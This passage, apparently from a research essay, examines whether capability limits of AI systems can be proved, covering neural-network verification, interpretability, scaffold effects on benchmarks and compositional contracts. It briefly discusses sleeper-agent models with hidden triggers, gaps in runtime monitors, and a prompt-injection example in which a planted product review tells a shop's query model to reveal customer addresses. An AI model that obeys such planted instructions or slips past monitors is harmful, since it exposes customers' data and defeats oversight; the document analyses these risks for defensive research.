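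But wider coverage would not have been enough. In the first collision, the system ordered a turn at the earliest opportunity, as any sensible rule for single decisions would require. Whether a turn prevents a collision depends on later advisories and the aircraft's motion, which a constraint on one output does not include.

Bak and Tran did prove one closed-loop result, that the system with rounded inputs is safe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks without rounding, but a developer could build the rounding into the product. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found the collision at 964.

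### Computing every state the system can reach

Bak and Tran's method is a form of reachability analysis, which computes all the states that can lead to a given set or follow from it. Many tools work forwards from the set of all starting states. They calculate a set that contains every possible state one step later, check whether it overlaps with the unsafe states, and repeat from the new set. Each set is usually slightly too large, and the excess carries over to the next step, as it did in the two-neuron loop.

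Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that tools that pass sets of possible states forward step by step lose too much precision, while tools that encode the network and the physics as one optimization problem do not scale to large networks. Their tool, CLIPPER, represents the whole run as one graph, with a copy of the network and the physics for each step. It calculates bounds for the whole graph, which preserves the connections between steps, and splits neurons or ranges of states where it needs tighter bounds. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but call scalability the central obstacle.

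A proof of this kind covers only a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, whereas an invariant holds for any number of steps. Two benchmarks in the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, use invariants. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose proposers combined the controller, the physics and a safety certificate into a single network. The certificate marks out a region of states, and the verifier has to show that the system never leaves it. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. The other benchmark, about the stability of a simulated quadrotor, has 275 parameters.

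Verifiers can handle much larger networks outside a loop. The largest in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 queries in the main track. It proved the property in 1,493 of them and found counterexamples in the other 1,082. The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks. Some of the original queries on those networks took days, but each query now has a limit of 116 seconds.

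Parameter counts can be misleading, because the input sets are often tiny. Some queries about the largest network change a single pixel, and in another benchmark the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Three of the seven verifiers that finished gave wrong results or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. Some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, because they rounded numbers differently.

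*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) names ARCH-COMP as the corresponding annual comparison for closed-loop systems. The paper lists scalability as a current challenge for verification, along with the limited range of properties that tools can express.

### How far verification has reached for transformers

VNN-COMP 2025 included a benchmark with two image-recognition transformers, one with two layers and one with three, each with about 70,000 parameters. Because transformers are hard to verify, the proposers had made them shallow and narrow and replaced a standard normalization step. The task was to prove that the classification of a small image stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255. The one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model is more than 13,000 times as large as either transformer.

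Another benchmark covers conversational safety, such as recognizing when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifier must prove that the classifier is correct everywhere in a box that contains many rewordings of one sentence. The proof covers only the small classifier, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proposers suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger systems.

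Other work addresses language models more directly. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) seeks tighter bounds on the softmax step in attention. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, which explores every run of a finite model, to generated text. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks to bound probabilities rather than give absolute guarantees. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating types of transformers to well-understood machines, such as automata, and using the theory of those machines to predict what the transformers can do.

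### What a proof about an agent would need

A proof about a language model in a scaffold must cover every prompt the scaffold can build. An input to an ACAS Xu network is five numbers, but a prompt is text, and a template with just 20 tokens of free text allows about 10¹⁰⁰ prompts. A template that inserts a web page allows far more.

If the scaffold can build only a few thousand prompts, a developer can run the model on all of them. Schuurmans did this with his 29 prompts, and Bak and Tran did something similar with their rounded aircraft states. The method works for a network of any size or design. It could suit a model that chooses from a fixed menu, but not an agent that reads web pages.

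The proof also needs a formal statement of the forbidden capability. For aircraft, a distance and an altitude are enough to define failure, but there is no comparable formula for "helps an attacker break into a computer." A developer could define harmful text as whatever a certain classifier flags, but the proof would then be about the classifier's outputs, including its mistakes.

A proof that a model cannot do a task may exclude the prompts that the model receives in a loop. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a model cannot multiply two twenty-digit numbers. The claim is false if it covers every prompt, because a prompt could contain the product and ask the model to copy it. The developer therefore has to exclude prompts that contain the answer, and probably those that contain most of the working. But a scaffold builds such prompts when it copies in earlier results from a notes file,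 so the proof does not apply to those calls.

The proof must also cover the scaffold's own code, and even simple branching can make this difficult. One VNN-COMP benchmark was based on a database index in which one network's output determines which network runs next. This switch was inconvenient or impossible for the verification tools to handle, so the benchmark's proposers trained a single larger network instead. Bak and Tran could handle switching between networks because there were only five possible previous advisories to try, whereas a scaffold may choose between many tools and prompts at every step.

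Finally, the proof needs a model of the environment. Bak and Tran described the motion of both aircraft with eight linear equations, partly because they assumed that the intruder never turns. An agent deals with websites, other programs and people, who may react to what it does. If the proof allows them to return any text, the next prompt could contain a complete solution to the task. If it assumes that they return only certain kinds of text, it no longer applies once one of them returns something else.

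## Can interpretability show that a capability is absent from a system?

The verifiers that checked ACAS Xu bounded what the networks output without explaining how they computed it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computation itself, which suggests another way to argue that a model lacks a capability:

1. Researchers know the network's mechanisms completely enough that the unexplained remainder could not contain the capability.
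2. The capability requires a particular internal mechanism.
3. No input activates such a mechanism.

If all three premises are true, the network lacks the capability. Current methods cannot show that the list of known mechanisms is complete or that no input activates the mechanism in question, though better methods might. But even a perfect account of the network would not show that a system built on it needs an internal mechanism for the task, because notes and repeated calls may take that mechanism's place.

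### How much of a network researchers can explain

Single neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to describe the model's activity in terms of features, which are patterns that often match a recognizable concept. A sparse autoencoder does this for one layer, using a small number of its many thousands or millions of features for each token.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method to build a replacement for most of an 18-layer language model. With 10 million features, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts by using only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

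To explain the output on one prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the replacement match the original exactly, then draw an attribution graph of how features influence each other and the output. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which have an effect but no explanation. On average, features supplied 80% of the input to the parts of the graph that mattered most, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt rather than to an error node.

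These scores do not cover attention, because the method takes the attention weights as given. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a three-option question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows the letter B. It did not show how the model identified option B as correct.

Coverage can be worst on unusual prompts. In one example, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. An argument that a capability is absent has to cover such prompts too.

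Google DeepMind has released sparse autoencoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that these tools introduce errors and miss some features that larger autoencoders find. It lists how much they miss, and how much that matters, among the open problems. It also reports that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

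*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) evaluates a crosscoder, a type of autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The crosscoder's reconstruction preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's predictions, but only 13% of the last layer's.

A newer method divides up the weights instead of the activity. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split nearly all the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and on average only 205 mattered for any one token. With every piece switched on, the reconstruction predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. When they switched off or weakened the pieces that supposedly did not matter, the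 figure fell to between 8% and 27%. They cite 10% for an earlier attempt that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, though comparisons between models are rough.

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.8 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Pieces that seem irrelevant to an input can therefore matter a great deal in some combinations, although the researchers argue that complete robustness to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

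Averages like these reveal little about rare capabilities. Suppose a skill affects one token in a million, and removing it raises the model's prediction error on that token by 10 units. The average error then rises by only 0.00001. The best reconstruction by Bushnaq and colleagues differs from the original by about 0.01, a thousand times as much, so it could lack the skill without anyone noticing.

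### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Researchers can show that a mechanism exists by finding one prompt that activates it, but they have to account for every prompt to show that none activates it. An attribution graph describes only one prompt, and by default it leaves out inactive features, of which there may be tens of millions.

Inactive features can explain a model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. They found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The comparison worked because they already had an idea of what to look for, whereas a developer who wants to rule out an unknown mechanism doesn't know which prompts to compare.

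A network may also contain several mechanisms for the same task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example with two binary inputs and six components, whose combined output always equals the second input. One component produces that output by itself, and two others produce it together. A researcher who finds either circuit has explained the behaviour but has not ruled out another mechanism for it.

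Hadad and colleagues use neural-network verifiers to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a small region around a chosen image. To do this, they connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input. Circuits found by ordinary sampling failed this test even when the regions were extremely small. Hadad and colleagues' circuits passed, but the guarantee applies only in those regions, and the experiments used image-recognition networks rather than language models.

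### Compact proofs

A compact proof turns an explanation of a network into a guarantee about its performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using transformers with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. Each model received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 models, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

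A computer can establish this accuracy exactly by running a model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. A model pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, then copies the numbers it attends to. Because of this structure, a proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs group cases together and assume the worst about each group. The researchers tried 102 strategies, including these:

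| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group cases and assume the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because they assumed that anything left unexplained did as much damage as possible. Small unexplained errors in several matrices could then add up to an estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as a key obstacle to applying the method more widely.

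*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended the method to networks trained on tasks such as composing permutations. A better explanation of those networks led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations.

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how a crosscoder could, in principle, supply the explanation automatically. The proof carries an error bound from layer to layer, and the bound can grow each time, as the interval bounds did in the two-neuron loop. The bounds were informative within a single feed-forward step but not for a whole model, and the paper calls the procedure "not yet practically applicable to large models".

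All of these proofs give lower bounds on accuracy, so they show that a model can do a task. Showing that it can't requires an upper bound. The framework of Gross and colleagues allows any scoring rule, so a researcher could try to prove a minimum rate of failure instead. But the researcher would then have to assume the opposite worst case, in which every unexplained part of the network helps with the task as much as possible. For a model that is largely unexplained, the bound would probably allow perfect accuracy.

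### Multiplication without a multiplication mechanism

Suppose researchers solve all these problems and prove that a model has no mechanism for multiplying two 12-digit numbers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) already reports something close to this. In that paper, ordinary fine-tuning left a model without the long-range connections between digits that multiplication requires. A second model learned to multiply after training that moved the intermediate steps from the written text into the network. This model uses attention to store the products of pairs of digits and retrieve them later. Researchers can therefore describe the mechanism, find it in one model and see that the other lacks the connections the mechanism requires.

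The model without the mechanism can still multiply as part of a system. For example, a scaffold can multiply 47 by 36 by calling the model repeatedly and keeping a running total in a notes file. In each call, the model multiplies two digits, then adds one digit from the running total and the carry from the previous call.

| Call | Question | Reply | Running total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 6 + 0 + 0 | 42 (write 2, carry 4) | 0002 |
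| 2 | 4 × 6 + 0 + 4 | 28 (write 8, carry 2) | 0282 |
| 3 | 7 × 3 + 8 + 0 | 29 (write 9, carry 2) | 0292 |
| 4 | 4 × 3 + 2 + 2 | 16 (write 6, carry 1) | 1692 |

At the end of each row of the multiplication, after calls 2 and 4, the scaffold writes the last carry in the next place.

Multiplying two 12-digit numbers takes 144 calls of the same kind, one for each pair of digits. No reply is larger than 99. Each question contains four digits, so there are only 10,000 possible questions, however long the numbers are. A developer can test the model on all of them in advance, as Schuurmans did with his 29 prompts. If every reply is correct and the model is deterministic, the system multiplies correctly every time.

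The proof about the network is still correct, but the algorithm is in the notes and the loop, so no analysis of the weights would reveal it.

A programmer supplied the algorithm here, as in Schuurmans's simulation, but a model that has learned the schoolbook method can write out the same steps itself as a chain of thought. Its weights then contain a mechanism for deciding which line to write next. This mechanism differs from one that computes the product internally, and a researcher who searched only for stored products would miss it.

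The argument could instead focus on the mechanisms for the individual steps. This procedure would fail if the model could not multiply single digits, add small numbers or copy from its notes. But almost any useful model has these abilities, and its developer could not remove them without ruining it. Many harmful tasks probably also consist mostly of ordinary steps, such as reading documentation, writing code and correcting errors.

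Interpretability could still support an argument that a system lacks a capability if the task included a step that the model had no mechanism for, that nobody could break down into easier steps, and that no tool could perform. The last two conditions concern the task and the rest of the system, so a developer needs evidence for them from outside the network.

### Studying the whole reasoning trace

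Because the written steps can carry the algorithm, some researchers study the whole chain of thought. *Thought Anchors* (2025) is about which steps in the chain matter. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues for resampling, in which researchers cut a chain at some point and let the model continue it many times. This can measure a sentence's resilience, roughly how readily its content returns after researchers remove it. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) links the text to the network by looking for a mechanistic account of the operations in a model's reasoning.

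In the multiplication example, we can test whether the later calls use the notes by changing the carry in the trace after the first call from 4 to 5. If the final answer becomes 1702, the later calls are using the notes. If it is still 1692, the model got the product some other way, perhaps by computing it internally.

Such experiments can show how a system does something, but they are weak evidence that it cannot do something, because a rare line of reasoning may not appear in any of the samples, and a different prompt or scaffold would produce different traces. McDougall and colleagues still list as open questions what happens inside a model when it uses a chain of thought, and what changes when the text does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

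### Inspecting the network at every call

A defender of interpretability might reply that each call runs the same network, so developers can inspect its internal activity during operation and don't need to predict every input. They would only have to find out whether the current input activates a mechanism, which is much easier than showing that no input ever could.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* offers early evidence that such monitoring might work. It reports significant interactions between features in sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, and suggests that these interactions could help detect anomalies.

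Inspecting a system while it runs gives evidence about each run, but it does not prove a bound before the system is used. It lets a developer say "we would probably notice if the system did this", which is weaker than "the system cannot do this". The claim gets weaker the more often the monitor misses the mechanism, and the example of the disguised request suggests that unusual prompts may be the hardest to interpret.

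The monitor also has to look at more than one call. In the multiplication example, it would see 144 elementary arithmetic problems, and only the notes file shows that they belong to one long calculation. In a system with low opaque serial depth, any long chain of reasoning has to pass through text, so reading the notes may reveal more than inspecting the network. If the model hands the calculation to Python, the network's activity can show at most that the model decided to write the code.

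Inspecting every call in detail would also take a lot of work. Ameisen and colleagues say that even a simplified attribution graph takes considerable time and effort to understand. A run of 1,000 calls with 300 tokens each would produce 300,000 graphs, one for each token. A practical monitor would have to rely on less demanding automatic signals, and the developer would need to test how often those signals fail.

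## How much does scaffolding change what the same model achieves?

Studying a network cannot show how much a loop or a notes file will add to it, so researchers measure this by keeping the weights fixed and changing only the program around the model. In such comparisons, scores have changed by less than one percentage point in some cases and by about 80 in others.

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

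Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The plan was for each model to attempt 139 questions, from the first two levels of difficulty, three times in each of three scaffolds:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls in a single loop.
- In planner-actor-rater, one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts with tools, and a third reviews progress.
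- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The largest difference was 28 percentage points. On the Level 2 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. The 28-point difference excludes runs affected by a fault in the software that connects to Anthropic's models. It falls to 14 points if failed runs count as wrong answers.

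| Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold on Level 2, failed runs counted as wrong | Same gap, runs affected by the fault left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The fault mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two scaffolds with a planning step, so counting the affected runs as wrong understates how much planning helped. Starace therefore treats the last column as the corrected result. But excluding those runs could distort the comparison if the fault occurred more often on difficult questions.

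The scaffolds behind the 28-point gap differed in their tools as well as in the structure of their loops. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead. The two scaffolds with identical tools raised Opus's odds of success by similar amounts, so the tools may explain much of the gap. The cause matters little for a capability bound, because the tools are part of the system.

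Noise alone can produce a small gap between the best and worst of three scores, even if the scaffolds are equally good, so GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may be partly noise. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes and completed only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and other teams should check its figures before anyone relies on them.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held on Level 1, where the gap, excluding the affected runs, was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The prediction failed on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all.

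The same scaffold can also help one model and hurt another. Haiku got only 22.6% of Level 1 questions right with planner-then-executor, 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. Gemini with planner-then-executor had the highest Level 2 score in the study, 86.0%, and the lowest cost, $0.23 per correct answer.

On Level 2, ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. After at least one tool error, 38% of ReAct attempts still ended in a correct answer, compared with 57% and 51% for the other two. Those two may recover more often because a reviewer catches the error or a written plan survives a failed step, but Starace did not test either explanation.

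### What the scaffold keeps between calls

Memory made a larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with how many people need. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning. The provider adapter preserves that reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six settings of reasoning effort:

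| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The adapter's best score was 37 points above the standard harness's best. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, with total costs of about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

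OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. It also started dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

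OpenAI benefits from high scores and recommends its own software as the remedy, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion. Those tests do not show how much each of the two features contributed. Retained reasoning can hardly be the whole explanation, because Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none.

The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. News coverage, including TNW's own, compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points above Sol. The adapter used for the 99.9% result accounts for the other 37 points.

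ARC Prize will continue to publish both scores. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter shows how a model performs with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI uses those features in its products, so anyone who wants to know what the model can do for customers needs the higher adapter score.

A third harness gave Astra a sandbox where it could run its own code. For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, search for moves and plan ahead. In a maze game with guards, it started with a navigation program, then added programs for combat and moving patrols and one that checked its predictions against what happened. The model thus built part of its own scaffold, and nobody could have included that part in a test designed in advance.

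### A whole solution or one move at a time

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi to argue that reasoning models have a fundamental limit. They asked each model for a complete list of moves and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but its accuracy fell to almost zero at about eight disks, which take 255. Near that point, the models' reasoning started getting shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left.

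Giving the models the algorithm did not help. Claude's errors also did not depend in any simple way on the number of moves. With ten disks, it made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with twelve it failed before the fiftieth move.

Five months later, Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk version using a smaller model with no reasoning mode. They asked it for one move per call and chose each move by vote. The error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, suggests in its 2025 blog post *Shattering the Illusion* that the earlier collapse came from how researchers had structured the task.

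The two experiments used different models, so they are not a controlled comparison. But both supplied a strategy, at least in the version where Shojaee and colleagues gave the algorithm, so the earlier failure did not come only from the difficulty of finding a plan. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same one-move design as a baseline on this puzzle and on a second one with sliding and jumping checkers. The model must give both the move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell a bad choice of move from a good move carried out wrongly.

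Reliability on this scale requires millions of calls. With at least three votes for each of 1,048,575 moves, the system needed more than 3.1 million replies. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the expected cost as roughly

c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of one reply, s the number of steps, k the required lead in votes, v the share of replies in the right format and of acceptable length, and p the accuracy of those replies. If p is close to 1 and few replies are invalid, a lead of three votes costs about three times as much as making each move once.

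This formula let the researchers choose a model before the full run. Among the company models they compared, o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token. But gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest total cost for a 95% chance of a flawless run, thousands of dollars less than the alternatives.

Voting is affordable only because each call returns a single move. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and each call has to return 1,000 moves. Only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so voting would require a huge number of replies before enough of them matched. By the paper's formulas, the million-step task would cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per call.

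A third approach is to have the model write a program that prints the solution, which avoids a long series of calls. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this for 15 disks with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. The full list of 32,767 moves would have exceeded the token limit that Shojaee and colleagues set, even at two tokens per move. But that limit cannot explain the collapse at eight disks, where the list has only 255 moves.

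The program shows that these models knew a method for solving the puzzle, a standard exercise in programming courses, but not that they could devise a method for an unfamiliar puzzle. On a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after about four moves, although the version with three pairs of people needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that training data contains few examples of the larger versions.

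Making one move per call may not help with such a puzzle if nobody supplies a strategy. Meyerson and colleagues list discovering plans as future work, and leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into simple steps. In early experiments, they let the agents divide up the task themselves and got promising results on multiplying large numbers.

### With and without written reasoning

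Turning off a model's reasoning mode tests how much written reasoning adds. In the standard harness, Astra scored 27.5 points higher at maximum reasoning effort than with no reasoning, although it did worse at low effort than with none. In the adapter, the difference between maximum effort and no reasoning was less than two points. How much written reasoning helps therefore depends on what else the scaffold provides.

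Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, at equal token budgets. Only the Claude comparison holds the model fixed, because the two DeepSeek models have different weights. On easy puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better, and the reasoning models often found the right answer early and then wasted tokens on wrong ones. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on the hardest ones the models scored zero with or without it.

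Even without a reasoning mode, a model in these tests writes out each move and reads it back, so it works in a loop rather than a single forward pass. The addition experiment by Sinha and colleagues came closer to testing a single pass, because the models without written reasoning had to give the total immediately.

### Comparisons that found little or no effect

In 2026, METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, compared commercial agent scaffolds with its own simpler ones and found no clear advantage for the commercial ones. Both kinds give the model tools and run it in a loop, so the result does not show how the model would perform without a scaffold.

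Of the studies that found small effects, the largest measured safety rather than ability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct calls with three scaffolds, using 62,808 observations of six models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.7 points, and a multi-agent scaffold lowered it by 0.6.

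The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question among several calls and combines the replies. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, mainly because it removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. When Gringras passed the options to every call, 40% to 89% of the loss disappeared. Changing the format without any scaffold had a larger effect. On one bias benchmark, models gave safe answers to 83.0% of multiple-choice questions and 99.2% of the same questions without options. With the same format, scaffolds typically changed scores by less than two points.

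These results are consistent with the gains on games and puzzles. A model can answer a question about social bias in one call, so memory and extra steps add little. The benchmarks also measure how a model tends to behave, whereas a capability bound is about what it can do.

The small averages also hide large effects on individual models. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a summary by the same researcher, reports that under map-reduce, the rate of avoiding sycophancy fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus but rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. These changes nearly cancel out in the average. Prompt wording also affected results. When the prompts in a simple chain of calls told models to look for biases, scores on the bias benchmark fell by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral), because the models overturned correct answers.

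Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and acknowledges this as a conflict of interest. The main conclusions hold when that model is excluded.

### When a scaffold makes a difference

A scaffold is most likely to help if the task takes many steps, the model can do each step fairly reliably, and the failures come from something other than the model's abilities. The model lacked memory in the ARC games and a way to stop errors from building up in the Towers of Hanoi. A scaffold adds little if one call is enough or if the simpler system already has the tools it needs. It can lower performance if it drops information, as map-reduce did, or requires a way of working that the model handles badly, as Haiku's results with planner-then-executor suggest.

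A developer can use these conditions to decide which scaffolds to test, but a small average effect is not an upper bound on what the next scaffold will add. An inability argument has to hold for the best scaffold that someone could realistically build. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the standard harness, and a developer who tested only that harness could have mistaken this score for the model's limit. Changing two settings raised it to 38.3%.

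Some properties of a system depend much less on the model. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, built a simulated mining settlement in which a ledger accepts or rejects every action. When they replaced the original hand-programmed agents with a language model and kept the ledger's rules fixed, the amount of work the agents completed changed greatly, but the ledger never accepted a false claim that a job was done. In another test, they fed the original agents false information, and the ledger rejected all 5,455 invalid attempts that followed. None of the experiments included a capable agent trying to get around the rules.

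## Can guarantees about components be combined into a guarantee about the system?

In the simulated mining settlement, the ledger kept out false claims no matter which program proposed the actions, so people could trust it without studying the agents. Compositional reasoning extends this idea to whole systems. Engineers prove properties of each component separately, then use them to derive a property of the whole system. They usually state those component properties as assume-guarantee contracts.

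### The basic rule

Suppose a model guarantees G whenever assumption A holds, and the rest of the system guarantees P whenever G holds. Then the whole system guarantees P whenever A holds. Joining the two implications this way lets people check each half without looking inside the other.

An online shop might use a model to turn staff questions, such as "How many orders did we ship in May?", into database queries. The shop wants to be sure that no query changes the data or reveals a customer's address (P). The database can ensure this if every query only reads, and only from the tables of orders and products (G). But current methods cannot prove that the model always writes such queries.

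The shop therefore puts a validator between the model and the database. This is ordinary code that parses each query and passes it on only if it meets the conditions in G.

| Component | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing | Nothing, except that it returns text |
| Validator | Nothing | Every query it passes on only reads, and only from the two permitted tables |
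| Database | Every query only reads, and only from the two permitted tables | The data stay unchanged and no query returns an address |

The last two rows are enough to prove P. The guarantee holds even if the model writes a command to delete everything, because the validator's contract doesn't depend on the model.

The contracts can be combined only if the validator guarantees everything the database's contract requires. Checking that a query begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, is not enough, because in many databases such a query can call a stored function that deletes rows. The proof would also fail if the orders table contained delivery addresses.

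A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes how the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport define a specification to include every run in which the component behaves as required, plus every run in which its surroundings break the assumption. If someone connects a second program directly to the database, bypassing the validator, the database can lose all its data without violating its contract.

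### When each part relies on the other

In an agent, the query results go into the next prompt, so the database also affects the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes this path among the weaknesses it covers. For example, a customer could write a product review containing an instruction to list all addresses, and the model might follow it after reading the review.

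Suppose the shop has no validator and relies on two contracts instead. The model queries only the permitted tables as long as the results contain no instructions. The results contain no instructions as long as the model queries only the permitted tables, because staff write everything in those tables. Each contract guarantees what the other assumes, but that doesn't prove that either guarantee holds. If the model queries the reviews from the start and the reviews contain instructions, both contracts are still satisfied, because neither component received the input its contract assumes.

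To rule this out, the contracts have to refer to time. Under one contract, if all results so far are free of instructions, the next query is permitted. Under the other, if all queries so far are permitted, the next result is free of instructions. The first prompt contains no results, so the first query is permitted, so the first result is free of instructions, and so on. This is the same induction as for an inductive invariant. If there were a failure, the component that failed first would have broken its contract while its assumption still held.

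The argument works only for guarantees that a run can break at a definite moment, such as "never reads an address". Suppose two agents each promise to eventually send their half of a report if the other does. Both can wait forever without breaking their promises, because there is no moment at which either fails first.

### Secure parts that leak when connected

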